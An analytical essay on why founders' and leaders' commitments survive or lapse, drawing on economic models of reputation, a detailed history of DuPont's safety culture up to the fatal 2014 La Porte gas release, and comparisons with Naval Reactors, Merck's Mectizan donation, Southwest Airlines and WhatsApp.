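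Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, asked why employees would protect a reputation that others had built. People who buy a car don't know which workers built it, but they know the brand's record and pay more if it is good. If workers share in the proceeds, they have jobs worth keeping and will avoid poor work that could get them fired. Jobs at a company with a bad reputation are worth less, so workers there have less reason to take care. In Tirole's model, two companies that hire the same kinds of people can end up with opposite reputations, and newcomers inherit the reputation of the company they join.

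A bad reputation can also last after the people who caused it have left. If lax management leads many workers to cut corners, they may keep doing so, because the company could discover their past conduct and fire them even if they reformed. Tirole found that the company might then never recover its reputation unless it dismissed its entire workforce, including the honest workers. Leaders may face a similar trap with promises. A successor at a company that people already distrust has less to lose by breaking another promise, because the company no longer has the benefit of being trusted.

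### Buyers who profit from broken promises

In Kreps's model, sellers pay for a good name and preserve it, but a buyer may also make money by using it up. In 1988 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that this could explain some of the profit in hostile takeovers, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes.

"Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers" (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) argues that employees do things for a company that pay off only if it treats them well later. They may learn skills that are useless elsewhere, or accept low wages when young because they expect higher ones when they are older. Shareholders benefit from this trust, so they appoint managers who will honor it. Once the employees have done their part, a buyer can remove those managers and cut wages or jobs. The buyer never made the promise and may feel no obligation to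 keep it. The old shareholders, who already gained from the employees' trust, gain again because the sale price reflects what the buyer can save by breaking the promise.

Researchers disagree about whether takeovers usually work this way. Bhide (1988) studied hostile takeovers and concluded that they did not lead to significant job losses or displace good managers. The typical buyer hoped to profit by splitting up a diversified company and selling its businesses. This is evidence against the idea that buyers profit mainly from mass layoffs, but a buyer can break other implicit promises, such as those about pay, without eliminating any jobs.

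Shleifer and Summers's argument doesn't depend on how common the practice is. A founder can solve the problem of her own temptation by choosing a trustworthy successor, but only as long as nobody can buy the company and replace that successor. The Carl Zeiss Foundation's limits on selling its shares prevent such a takeover.

### Who pays for a broken promise?

Chief executives do seem more likely to lose their jobs when they break their own promises. Majzoubi, Murray and Mayew (2026), in *Shaping expectations, losing flexibility*, used language models to find 74,017 promises in earnings calls, and they counted a delayed promise as broken. Each broken promise went with about 22% higher odds of dismissal, so a chief executive with a 5% chance of dismissal would have about a 6% chance with one more broken promise. Some of this may reflect poor performance, which can both prevent a chief executive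 from delivering and lead the board to look for someone else.

In a study reported by Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, even promises about sustainability covered only 33.7 months on average. A founder's rule lasts much longer. The study does not show that boards also punish successors for breaking inherited promises.

New chief executives make more promises than established ones, apparently because they have no record yet and need to win confidence. A successor will therefore often have new promises to keep as well as the old ones, and the company may not be able to afford both. If the 22% figure reflects a real penalty, the successor has a reason to put the new promises first.

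*Managerial Legacies, Entrenchment and Strategic Inertia* (Casamatta and Guembel, 2007) gives another reason why a successor may treat an inherited plan differently. In its model, a chief executive's reputation depends on whether the strategy they originally chose succeeds, so they work hard to make it succeed and would even look better if a replacement strategy failed. An equally able successor has no such stake in the old plan, so a company that wants to change its strategy will also change its leader. The paper's example is DaimlerChrysler, which kept Jürgen Schrempp through years of poor results and dropped his plan for a worldwide car company when it replaced him. If a founder's pledge works like a strategy, the founder has a personal reason to prove it right, and a board that wants to end it has a reason to replace the founder.

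Some pledges may never have been commitments. In 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business association, that promised to consider employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. According to Goleman, writing for the consulting firm Korn Ferry, researchers then contacted the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Only 48 replied, and only one said its board had approved it. The researchers thought the most plausible explanation was that the chief executives didn't see the statement as a commitment to make a major change.

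The survey received too few replies to establish how many boards approved. Some chief executives may also have thought they were describing what their companies already did. But a board normally has a say in major changes, so the lack of approval makes it less likely that these companies planned one. It also means that when a signatory left, the remaining directors had no decision of their own to defend.

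Pledges with quick rewards can still lead to real changes. Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Green Pledges*, found that American companies' share prices rose significantly when they announced plans to cut carbon emissions. The companies had then already received much of their reward, so by the logic of time inconsistency they could have done nothing more. Yet the pledges also predicted sizable falls in emissions, especially in polluting industries. Some of these companies may have been planning to cut emissions anyway, but investors were right, on average, to take the pledges seriously.

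## What happened to DuPont's founding safety culture?

DuPont's founder, Éleuthère Irénée du Pont, had more reason than most leaders to keep his promises about safety, because he lived beside his gunpowder mills. He began building them on Brandywine Creek in Delaware in 1802, and he and his wife raised seven children in a house overlooking the mills. In 2014, after the company had spent decades selling its safety methods to other firms, a gas release killed four workers at its insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas.

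*Two Centuries of Process Safety at DuPont* traces the company's modern safety program back to its founder. Klein wrote this history as a DuPont employee, before the deaths at La Porte. It draws partly on documents at the Hagley Museum and Library and partly on modern books about DuPont, one of which the company published.

### Gunpowder mills on the Brandywine

Du Pont's original plans placed the buildings "at prudent distances from each other" so that one explosion would not set off the next. Each mill had a light roof and thick granite walls on three sides, and the fourth side faced the creek, so a blast would go out over the water instead of toward workers and other mills. In 1811 du Pont issued written safety rules. At some point the yards also banned metal objects and made carrying matches grounds for immediate dismissal, according to a museum marker reproduced in the Historical Marker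 Database's *The Powdermen*.

The evidence for the most striking rule is weaker. Klein quotes a notice under the founder's name that barred employees from a new or rebuilt mill until a top manager had personally run it. Klein's source for the notice is a 1995 book, *Industrial Safety Is Good Business: The DuPont Story*, whereas the plans and the 1811 rules come from the archive. If the notice is genuine, it made the people who declared a mill ready bear the risk of being wrong.

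The family shared the danger. The founder's father died in 1817 after helping fight a fire at the factory, and an explosion in March 1818 killed 34 people, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *Company Chronology*. At least one explosion injured the founder's wife and badly damaged their house. Du Pont also set up pensions for the families of workers who died, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *The du Ponts*.

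After 1818 he changed the design of the mills. When one blew up two years later, he wrote that nobody was hurt and that the new construction had kept the blast from spreading. He was writing to a customer, who would have wanted to hear that the factory was safe, but later figures partly support him. Hagley Museum and Library's *Mill Explosions* counts 288 explosions and 228 deaths before the yards closed in 1921, or about one explosion every five months. William Hulbert du Pont's *Explosions at the Du Pont Powder Mills* notes that only 60 of the explosions killed anyone. The walls and the spacing are probably part of the reason, though some mills may also have been empty when they exploded.

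Neither Klein nor the museum compares these figures with other powder makers' figures, so we can't tell from them whether DuPont was unusually safe. But they do show that nobody on the Brandywine could have forgotten why the precautions existed. Mary Braden Jackson, who was born in 1895 and grew up beside the yards, recalled that her neighbors could tell from the sound which mill had exploded, and therefore who had probably died.

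Most of the founder's known precautions, such as spacing the mills apart, concerned process safety rather than everyday injuries like those from slipping on the stairs.

### From family supervision to safety departments

The founder's son Henry ran the company until 1889 and spent so much time in the yards that workers called him "Boss Henry". In the early 1900s DuPont expanded into dyes, paints and plastics, and the family could no longer supervise the whole business from one house.

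In 1911 a management meeting ranked safety first, quality second and cost last among the priorities in making explosives. Later that year DuPont began to set up safety commissions. They wrote rules for operating methods, inspections and injury reports, and sent every plant an indexed book of these rules. In 1913 the commissions for three departments met for more than two weeks and made 300 recommendations. DuPont added a permanent Safety Division in 1915. It inspected plants, reviewed the designs of new ones and trained its own safety engineers, because few technical schools taught the subject. Rules and offices thus took over what the du Ponts had done in person, a process Weber called routinization.

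According to a history of accident prevention that DuPont wrote in 1932, the company's death rate fell from 5.66 per million hours of work in 1910 to 0.09 in 1931. For someone working 2,000 hours a year, the annual chance of dying on the job fell from about 1 in 88 to about 1 in 5,600. Klein credits the safety programs. They probably helped a great deal, but DuPont had also closed the Brandywine mills and moved into products less likely to explode, which should have lowered the rate anyway.

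DuPont continued to treat safety as an unsolved problem. In 1933 H. L. Miner, a safety manager, warned in a letter titled "Accidents Are Increasing" that past successes would not prevent future accidents.

### New rules after each disaster

DuPont's modern process safety program began after a 1965 disaster at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killed 12 people and injured 61. Managers then told every site to look for ways it could suffer a catastrophe and to check each year that changes to its processes had not created new hazards. By 1979 these instructions had grown into a company-wide guideline.

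The company tightened its rules again after 1984, when methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 2,000 people, by Klein's figure. DuPont used the same chemical to make an insecticide. Its researchers developed a process that used up the chemical almost as soon as it formed, so the company no longer had to ship or store it. DuPont's 1985 guidance on 15 highly toxic materials called for automatic gas detectors where appropriate.

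In 1968 DuPont set up a business to sell its safety systems. By 2015 the business had worked with more than 1,700 clients in 100 countries, according to a company spokesman quoted in *DuPont safety record questioned after OSHA fines, deaths* (Mordock, 2015). A valuable reputation for safety gives managers a reason to protect it, as in Kreps's model of a company's good name. But customers cannot easily inspect a chemical plant, so a company can profit from looking safe as well as from being safe.

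### Belle and Buffalo

In January 2010, DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, had three leaks within 33 hours. In the last, a hose burst and released phosgene, a gas that armies used as a weapon in the First World War, killing Carl Fish, a 58-year-old worker. DuPont should have replaced the hose at least once a month but had used it for seven months, according to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report, video on chemical release*.

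The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but does not punish companies, concluded that an enclosure around the phosgene could have saved Fish. DuPont's engineers had considered one in a 1988 memo that the Center for Public Integrity describes, which weighed several ways of handling phosgene. They estimated that an enclosed plant would save 14.4 lives over 10,000 years compared with an open one. They conceded that the business could afford the $2 million enclosure, but worried that it would set "a precedent for all highly toxic material activities".

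DuPont called the memo, then 22 years old, irrelevant to the 2010 accident, according to EHS Today's *CSB investigation on three accidents at DuPont Belle WVa plant*. But the company still knew that it needed an enclosure. A 2004 hazard analysis had identified the need again, and managers then extended the deadline four times by 2009 without building it, according to EHS Today's *Did DuPont Prioritize Cost Over Safety at Belle, W.Va., Facilities*.

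Each leak at Belle also followed an earlier incident that DuPont had investigated and made a plan to correct, but the accidents recurred (Insurance Journal, 2011).

In November 2010, a tank exploded at DuPont's Yerkes plant near Buffalo, New York, and killed one worker. Flammable vinyl fluoride had built up undetected, according to PR Watch's *DuPont Rakes in Federal Dollars Despite History of Hazards*.

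DuPont's responses to both accidents satisfied the safety board. After the Belle accident, the board asked DuPont to clarify its rules for reviewing changes to equipment and procedures, and it closed that recommendation in April 2013. The board's chairman said he was "extremely pleased" that DuPont had extended the new procedures from Yerkes to all its American plants. Nineteen months after the board closed its recommendation on reviewing changes, workers at La Porte rearranged their pipes without such a review.

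### How the gas escaped at La Porte

The La Porte plant made an insecticide using methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical that smells like rotten cabbage. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) explains how roughly 24,000 pounds of the chemical escaped.

The trouble started when DuPont installed a $20 million incinerator in 2011 to increase production and cut emissions. The pipes carrying waste gas to it had low points where liquid collected, which raised the pressure in other equipment. DuPont had not installed anything to remove the liquid safely, so managers told operators to open valves by hand and drain it inside the building. From January 2014, the daily instructions required this once per shift. Everyone assumed the liquid was mostly water, but nobody had analyzed it.

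Operators had no special breathing equipment for the job. DuPont's own rules required a written safety plan before anyone opened a valve on a hazardous pipe, but people at the plant didn't realize the rule covered this draining. In 2014, two shifts suggested changing the pipes to remove the low points. Weeks before the accident, employees working on another solution wrote that the draining was "not a good practice", but it continued.

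On November 10, 2014, an unrelated problem shut down the unit. Water got into the pipe that supplied methyl mercaptan and, in the cold weather, combined with the chemical to form an ice-like plug. DuPont's engineers had foreseen this in a 2011 hazard analysis, but they gave it the lowest risk rating, so they did not have to add safeguards.

On November 14 engineers and managers decided to melt the plug by running hot water over the outside of the pipe. Methyl mercaptan expands when it warms, so workers opened valves to let it escape into the waste gas pipes. The open valves also gave the liquid a route into the building once the plug melted. Nobody carried out a hazard analysis or wrote a procedure, and the day shift explained the plan to the night shift supervisor only in conversation. The written log contained just a brief note that workers were unplugging the pipe.

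The plug melted early the next morning, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste gas pipes. At 2:51 a.m. alarms signaled high pressure. The operators took this for their usual problem with water, and someone, probably the shift supervisor, Wade Baker, went to the third floor and opened the drain valves as usual. Methyl mercaptan poured out, turned to vapor and killed him.

The gas detectors did little to help. DuPont had set them to go off at 25 parts per million, although the legal ceiling was 10 and federal health researchers recommended a limit of 0.5. The alarms appeared only in the control room, and no lights or sirens warned people inside the building. They had gone off 32 times in the previous 17 hours while workers tried to clear the plug. People can smell methyl mercaptan at two parts per billion, far below a dangerous level, so operators had become used to the odor and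 even sniffed for it to confirm leaks. When three more alarms went off at about 3:25 a.m., operators in the control room did not realize that a major release was under way.

Crystle Wise, an operator who had also gone to help with the pressure problem, radioed for help. Three colleagues ran in without breathing equipment, and one of them, Robert Tisnado, died. His brother Gilbert followed with three emergency respirators and gave one to a man who then escaped. Gilbert died beside Robert before he could connect his own air supply. Wise also died. The plant's emergency truck, which carried breathing equipment, would not start.

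### The audit finding that nobody fixed

Neither of the building's two rooftop ventilation fans was working that night. One had been out of service since June. Operators had switched off the other on October 20 because of a loud noise and filed an "urgent" repair order, which at La Porte normally meant a repair within two or three days. The safety board thought that much gas would probably have been lethal even with both fans running. But DuPont's procedures called for "restricted access" to the building when a fan failed. They did not define the phrase, and people came and went as usual.

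DuPont's own auditors had found no evidence in 2009 that anyone had tested whether the ventilation worked, and they recommended regular tests. The plant set up its maintenance software to generate work orders for the tests and marked the matter as closed in March 2010. The first test was due that November, but workers did not do it until 2012. They measured the airflow on one side of the building without deciding what result would be acceptable. They never tested the side where the gas later escaped.

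DuPont tracked how quickly its plants closed such items, which encouraged them to close an item once they had a plan for it. This kind of decoupling can be hard for senior managers to see, because the figures would have shown the work as complete. Outside auditors made a similar mistake in 2007, when they passed the gas detectors just because the detectors existed.

### How DuPont measured its safety culture

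In the 1990s DuPont noticed that some of its plants had many more injuries than others. A company team concluded that the safest plants had a distinctive culture and drew the Bradley Curve, a graph on which injuries fall as the culture grows stronger. DuPont later adopted a 24-question survey to place each plant on the curve. The survey covered leadership, procedures and organization, but only as they related to personal safety, such as preventing falls and cuts.

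From 2007 DuPont turned the answers into a single score and called any plant with 80 or more "World Class". Plants with higher scores tended to have lower injury rates, so the survey measured something real. But the company used injury rates to confirm that the survey worked, and neither could show whether a plant was likely to have a major gas release. La Porte's last survey before the accident was in 2012, and it rated the plant "World Class".

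DuPont had good reason to know about this weakness. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of process safety. DuPont's consulting business responded with 13 process safety questions, which it offered to clients as an optional addition, but DuPont chose not to use them in its own plants. Its corporate standard recommended assessing process safety culture separately, but La Porte had never formally done so.

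Employees' comments on the 2012 survey were more informative than the score. One professional employee felt that the plant's processes might have become less safe because its initiatives produced documents instead of improvements. A supervisor believed the plant's "passion" for safety had slipped over ten years, though another said managers had shown that production was a low priority for them. In July 2014 a supervisor told a consultant the plant had hired to increase production that safety had been on a "long slow slide". He added that people now concentrated on keeping the number of incidents down and making it look good.

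The bonus system gave them a reason to do so. Workers earned a bonus for meeting financial and production goals, and the plant reduced it for injuries. In 2011 the first three injuries did not affect the bonus, a fourth cut it by 10%, a fifth by 20%, and six or more by 25%. By 2014 every reported injury cut the whole group's bonus by 5%, up to a maximum of 50%. Reporting a cut hand therefore reduced colleagues' bonuses, but a broken fan or an overdue test did not. The safety board did not establish that anyone had hidden an injury, and it found no record of workers objecting to the scheme before the accident.

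Schein argued that leaders teach mainly through what they measure. If he was right, La Porte's managers were teaching employees to avoid recorded injuries. The same bias appears in the table, which compares DuPont with its competitors using figures Mordock collected from the companies and their trade association.

| Company | Average recordable incident rate, 2007–2014 | Worker deaths, 2007–2015 |
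|---|---|---|
| Dow | 0.24 | 2 |
| DuPont | 0.75 | 8 |
| BASF | 0.77 | 0 |
| Honeywell | 0.97 | 1 |
| 3M | 1.47 | 0 |

DuPont had the second-lowest incident rate and the most deaths. The death counts are not adjusted for company size, and half of DuPont's deaths came from one night. But an outsider could not have guessed from the incident rates that DuPont had so many deaths. In 2013, the year before the La Porte accident, the National Safety Council gave DuPont an award for excellence in safety.

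### The criminal case

In 2015 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited DuPont for violations at La Porte and added it to a list of severe violators. The agency's head called the deaths "evidence of a failed safety program" (U.S. Department of Labor, 2015). DuPont contested fines of $372,000 and never reopened the insecticide unit.

Federal prosecutors later charged DuPont and Kenneth Sandel, who had run the unit, with knowingly violating safety regulations and negligently releasing a dangerous chemical, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DuPont and former employee charged 2014 fatal La Porte incident*. In April 2023 both pleaded guilty to negligence. The judge ordered DuPont to pay a $12 million penalty and serve two years of probation, and sentenced Sandel to one year of probation. DuPont also had to give $4 million to a wildlife foundation for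 projects to improve air quality nearby. Including related civil cases, DuPont's penalties and payments for the accident totaled $19.26 million, according to EPA's *DuPont and former employee sentenced for plant explosion that killed four* (2023).

The pleas are consistent with people failing to notice or fix a danger, rather than choosing to accept it. But defendants and prosecutors often settle on a lesser charge, so the pleas don't rule out the more serious accusation.

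By then DuPont had merged with Dow, and the combined company had split up. When Courthouse News asked DuPont about the case, a spokesman referred its questions to Corteva, which had taken over the insecticide business. Corteva said it deeply regretted the deaths.

### Did the founding culture decay?

The simplest explanation is that DuPont once had a strong safety culture and lost it. The supervisors' comments support this. So does Michael Wright, the United Steelworkers' safety director, who told Mordock that the company had "gone downhill" over the previous few years. Mordock found one on-the-job death of a DuPont employee between 1995 and 2007, and eight worker deaths in the next eight years. But the second count includes contractors and the first may not, so the increase could be smaller than it looks.

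Some of the problems were also old. In 1988, DuPont's engineers were worrying about the precedent a phosgene enclosure would set. After the La Porte accident, the company reanalyzed the hazards of its insecticide unit with a more thorough method. Employees told the safety board that this produced hundreds of new tasks, although the plant had been doing such analyses for more than 30 years. The safeguards may have been weak for decades without an accident revealing the weakness.

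Celeste Monforton, a former OSHA analyst, suspected that the reputation had always been an illusion. She noted that OSHA rarely inspects such plants and had found the problems only because people had died. DuPont also had a commercial interest in a story that began with its founder, and Klein's history appears selective. Klein writes that explosions "did occasionally occur" on the Brandywine, where there were 288. The history gives death rates for 1910 and 1931 but none for later years, so readers cannot tell whether the improvement lasted.

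But the granite walls, the two-week meetings of 1913 and the redesign after Bhopal are hard to explain if DuPont's safety culture was an illusion. Parry Norling, a former DuPont safety director, remembered compulsory driving courses, and a ban on desk pencils that the company would hardly have needed just to look safe. The pencils were banned because they could roll onto the floor and trip someone.

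The evidence best fits the view that DuPont's commitment to personal safety outlasted its commitment to process safety. Its injury rates stayed low, which its surveys, bonuses and awards all rewarded, but it was slow to deal with fans, hoses and audit findings. Even the low injury rates are somewhat uncertain, because the bonus gave workers a reason not to report injuries. If the supervisors were right, the safety culture also declined somewhat, and the injury figures would have helped to hide it.

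If this is correct, the part of DuPont's safety culture that lasted dates mainly from after the founder's time. He designed his mills to contain explosions, while the ban on pencils comes from a later tradition of preventing everyday accidents. DuPont could describe both as one "core value" dating from 1802, and its low injury rate seemed to confirm that it was still keeping the founder's commitment. Snecma's employees similarly kept believing their company was independent while it relied on foreign partners.

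The two kinds of safety probably separated because injuries kept reminding people of the danger, while disasters had become too rare to do so. On the Brandywine, explosions had averaged more than two a year, and the owners' family could hear them from the house.

The owners had also shared the risk. At La Porte, the shift supervisor faced the same danger as the operators, but the instruction to drain the pipes by hand had come from the unit's managers. Under the rule Klein attributes to the founder, a senior manager would have had to try the procedure first.

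## Which founders' pledges lasted elsewhere, and which did not?

Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, has kept most of its founder's methods since he left in 1982. Admiral William Houston, who runs the program, told senators in his *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026) that he had led the sea trials of two new submarines in 2025, a practice much like the one DuPont's founder reportedly set for new powder mills. The drug company Merck has also kept an open-ended promise from 1987 to give away a medicine. But Southwest Airlines and WhatsApp both ended long-standing commitments in 2025.

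### Naval Reactors after Admiral Rickover

Hyman Rickover led Naval Reactors from 1948 until he retired in 1982, at 81. He insisted on cautious designs, strict control from headquarters and one identifiable person responsible for each piece of work. He was "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry", according to the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, so many people would have welcomed looser control after he left.

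Rickover's successor, Admiral Kinnaird McKee, recalls in *ADM McKee Oral History Part 2 June 2000* (2014) that the two nuclear shipbuilders were among them. Rickover had fought them over claims for cost overruns, which he called fraudulent. McKee wanted the program's powers written into law before he took over. Supporters quietly added the powers to an unrelated bill about captured German war art, but industry lobbyists defeated the amendment. President Reagan issued an executive order instead, on February 1, 1982.

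The order is meant to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices" (Reagan Library, 1982). It puts one director in charge of the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and serves for eight years unless the heads of both departments agree to change the term. The director also enforces safety standards, supervises training and has a say in choosing reactor operators.

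In 1984 Congress passed a law keeping the order in force "until changed by law", as Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012) records, so no later president can withdraw it alone. Congress reenacted the same wording in December 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). McKee credits the law with stopping Clinton's political appointees who wanted to change parts of the program. He had fought for the law and may overrate it, but a retired founder's personal authority would have done little to stop those appointees.

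The law could not make Rickover's staff stay, and McKee feared that many would leave in anger at how the government had handled Rickover's departure. He persuaded them that the program's principles would not change, even though his daily methods would. One section head turned down an offer of more than $300,000 a year from a British company. McKee refused to spend six months as Rickover's deputy because he had seen too many heirs apparent fail. When a retired Rickover colleague proposed an advisory group to oversee McKee, he told the energy secretary to trust him or find someone else.

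McKee continued Rickover's interviews with officer candidates and described his own as just as tough but less harsh. Houston still interviews hundreds of candidates himself. Those accepted spend 24 weeks in a classroom and 24 training on a working reactor, and must learn why each procedure exists as well as how to follow it, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). Officers later take an examination set by headquarters, and future captains take a course there.

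The eight-year term has proved weaker than the rest of the design. According to Breaking Defense, it was meant to let a director do the job without worrying about a transfer, and then retire. But in 2015 President Obama nominated Admiral John Richardson to lead the whole Navy only two and a half years into Richardson's term (Defense One, *Obama Nominates Nuclear Chief To Head Navy*, 2015). John Lehman, who had helped design the post as Navy secretary, objected that this set a dangerous precedent (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Obama Torpedoes the Nuclear Navy*, 2015). A director who hopes for promotion has a reason to please the people who can grant it. Richardson's successor, however, served more than eight years, until January 2024 (Randall, *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command*, 2024).

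By April 2026 the Navy's ships had traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). Lehman wrote in 2015 that they had never had a nuclear incident, while the Soviet fleet had had many. That record covers only reactors. The Department of Energy also lists two nuclear submarines as lost at sea, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, both in Rickover's time. The order may have helped keep the record good since 1982, but the program might have stayed careful without it.

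Keeping Rickover's standards takes money and long training, and it limits what shipbuilders and the rest of the Navy can decide for themselves. But the Navy also benefits. Foreign governments are willing to admit its nuclear ships to more than 150 ports, which the Department of Energy attributes to the program's reliability.

### Merck's promise to give a drug away

Roy Vagelos was Merck's chief executive, not its founder. In October 1987 he announced that Merck would donate Mectizan, a treatment for the parasitic disease river blindness, "as much as needed, for as long as needed". According to Merck, its researcher William Campbell suggested trying the drug on people in 1978, and the first human trials followed in 1981. The people who needed the drug were too poor to buy it, so Merck gave up few sales, but it took on the cost of making the drug with no upper limit.

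Merck also put much of the work outside the company. The Mectizan Donation Program's secretariat is at the Task Force for Global Health, a separate organization, and an expert committee has helped set the program's strategy since 1988. A later chief executive who wanted to save money would have to refuse treatments that the program had already approved, and health officials in dozens of countries would notice.

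Later chief executives expanded the pledge. In 1998, after Vagelos had retired, Merck extended the donation to lymphatic filariasis, another parasitic disease, in places where both diseases occur. Lawrence (2022), in *The Mectizan Donation Program Celebrates 35 Years*, reports that the program had approved 4.6 billion treatments in all. It approved 364 million in 2021, nearly three times its yearly average.

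These figures come from Merck's partners and show how much Merck gave, but not what the donation cost it. The tablets may cost Merck little to make in such quantities, and the donation has earned it decades of praise. Merck has never had to choose between giving the drug to these patients and selling it to them at a profit. Its promise will also end once the diseases are gone.

### Southwest's free bags and secure jobs

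Two unusual practices at Southwest Airlines lasted long after its co-founder Herb Kelleher stepped down as chief executive in 2001. The airline let passengers check two bags free, and it avoided mass layoffs. Keeping bags free became costly only when other airlines began to charge for them. Southwest then advertised the difference with the slogan "bags fly free", which it trademarked, according to KSL's *Southwest Airlines is getting rid of free checked baggage*.

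Southwest had kept its commitment to avoid layoffs through at least one severe test. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, other airlines dismissed large numbers of people. Southwest didn't, partly because employees gave back some of their pay, according to McGraw Hill's *Southwest Airlines Lays Off Employees for the First Time* (2025). Ascott (2025) notes in *Southwest's First Layoffs In 54 Years Shatters Loyalty* that the airline had also avoided mass layoffs and furloughs through the industry's other downturns.

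Both practices ended within a few months. On February 17, 2025, Southwest announced it would cut 1,750 jobs, or 15% of its corporate workforce. Its chief executive, Bob Jordan, called the decision "unprecedented in our 53-year history", according to Fortune (2025). Jordan told employees that management and office functions had for many years grown faster than the airline's operations, Schlangenstein reports in *Southwest to cut 15% of corporate jobs in first-ever layoffs*. FlightGlobal puts the expected savings at about $210 million in 2025 and $300 million in 2026. Pilots and flight attendants kept their jobs, so a narrower version of the commitment survived.

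In March Southwest announced that it would charge most passengers for checked bags. The fees, $35 for the first bag and $45 for the second, took effect on May 28, according to Airways' *Southwest Officially Ends Decades-Long Free Baggage Policy*. Jordan said the aim was to return to the profits that "both we and our shareholders expect".

The decision reversed what Southwest had told investors the previous September. Executives had then called free bags the most important feature separating the airline from its rivals. They estimated that fees would bring in $1.5 billion a year but lose $1.8 billion in business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. Wall Street had long believed that free bags were a waste of money. Southwest may have found new evidence over the winter, or the September figures may have been partly an argument against the activist investors pressing it for higher profits.

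### WhatsApp's rule against ads

WhatsApp's founders had a rule against advertising, but selling the app to Facebook gave control of that rule to a company that depended on advertising revenue. In 2024, the year before ads appeared in the app, Meta's advertising revenue exceeded $160 billion, according to Campaign Asia's *WhatsApp officially introduces ads in updates tab*.

Brian Acton proposed making money from WhatsApp without ads by giving users a number of free messages and charging for any beyond that. In his account, which Quiroz-Gutierrez repeats, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that this would not scale, and Acton told her she really meant that it would not make as much money. If he remembered the conversation correctly, Facebook rejected his plan, which would have respected the founders' rule, because it was less profitable, not because WhatsApp needed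 ads to survive.

Meta denied as late as 2023 that it was considering ads in WhatsApp, according to Marketing Brew's *Ads are coming to WhatsApp* (2025). When the ads arrived two years later, a spokesperson said the company had been talking about them for years. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and anyone who believed the denial would have thought the rule against ads was safe.

Meta instead made users new, narrower promises. It said that it would never sell phone numbers to advertisers and that personal messages, calls and group memberships would not affect which ads people saw, according to The Star's *WhatsApp introduces first major advertising features* (2025). Users could see whether WhatsApp had ads, but they can't easily check how Meta chooses them.

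### The cases side by side

| Case | What was promised | What carried it after its author left | Cost of keeping it | What preserved or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Strict central control of reactor safety, training and staffing | A law, a powerful director and long-serving staff | Long training and less freedom for shipbuilders; no total known | In force after 44 years; repeal would take an act of Congress |
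| Merck | Free Mectizan, as much and for as long as needed | An outside secretariat and an expert committee | Making hundreds of millions of treatments a year; few lost sales | In force after 39 years; successors extended it |
| Southwest's bags | No charge for two checked bags | Daily practice, advertising and a trademarked slogan | None, by the airline's 2024 estimate | Ended in May 2025 under pressure from investors |
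| Southwest's jobs | No mass layoffs, in practice | Custom and the example of earlier crises | About $300 million in 2026 | Ended in February 2025 to cut costs |
| WhatsApp | No ads | Facebook's assurance, and the founders until 2018 | Advertising revenue from more than 2 billion users | Ended in June 2025, when Meta wanted that revenue |

### How well does each explanation fit?

None of the pledges failed because people forgot them. Jordan knew that the layoffs broke with Southwest's whole history, and the founders' slogan against ads was still famous when Meta dropped their rule. Memory may have helped the other two commitments survive, since Naval Reactors teaches its operators the reasons for their procedures and Merck has repeated the same sentence for decades. But memory was not enough at Southwest, where managers went ahead with the layoffs even though they remembered what they had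 promised.

If a company's identity protects its commitments, Southwest's free bags should have lasted. Its executives described them as what most set the airline apart, then announced fees less than six months later. Reinterpretation better explains what happened at WhatsApp, because Meta could maintain that its ads left private chats alone. *As WhatsApp Evolves — Now With Ads — So Should the Rules* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the ads were eroding the app's core identity as a private messaging service. Southwest could not reinterpret its policy in the same way, because whether passengers pay for a bag is not open to interpretation.

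Four of the five commitments in the table date from their organizations' early years, and of those only Rickover's has survived. The fifth, Merck's, came long after the company's founding and has also lasted. An early start therefore does not separate the commitments that lasted from those that ended. Supporters of imprinting could call 1987 a sensitive period at Merck, but their main evidence would be the pledge itself.

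Weber's routinization explains these cases better. Naval Reactors and Merck both turned a leader's decision into offices and procedures, while WhatsApp's founders left little more than an assurance. But Southwest's check-in staff carried out its free-bag policy every day for more than half a century, and the chief executive was still free to end it. Rickover's admirers protected his methods even from those in charge, by requiring an act of Congress to repeal the order.

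Routinization and staff selection could each explain why Naval Reactors kept its methods, and the case cannot separate their effects. The order gives the director a say in choosing people, and those people then keep the order's methods alive. Southwest is a more informative case. Its employees had given up pay to prevent layoffs, which suggests they believed in avoiding them, though they were also protecting their own jobs. That belief did not protect the corporate staff from layoffs in 2025, because the employees did not make the decision.

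Time inconsistency fits the WhatsApp case closely, because any benefit Facebook got from its assurance came years before most of the cost. Incentives also explain the two commitments that lasted. Merck could sell few tablets to the people who receive them free, and a director of Naval Reactors who expects to retire from the job gains little by lowering its standards. Routinization predicts the same outcome in all three cases, so we can't tell from them which explanation matters more.

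Incentives don't explain as easily why Southwest started charging for bags. If the airline believed its own estimate, it had a financial reason not to, and the reputation model would also have predicted that it would keep them free. The executives' incentives may have differed from the airline's. Charging for bags might have hurt the airline slowly, while the executives could have lost their jobs quickly by resisting impatient investors. That is plausible, but I don't know of any evidence that it was their reason.

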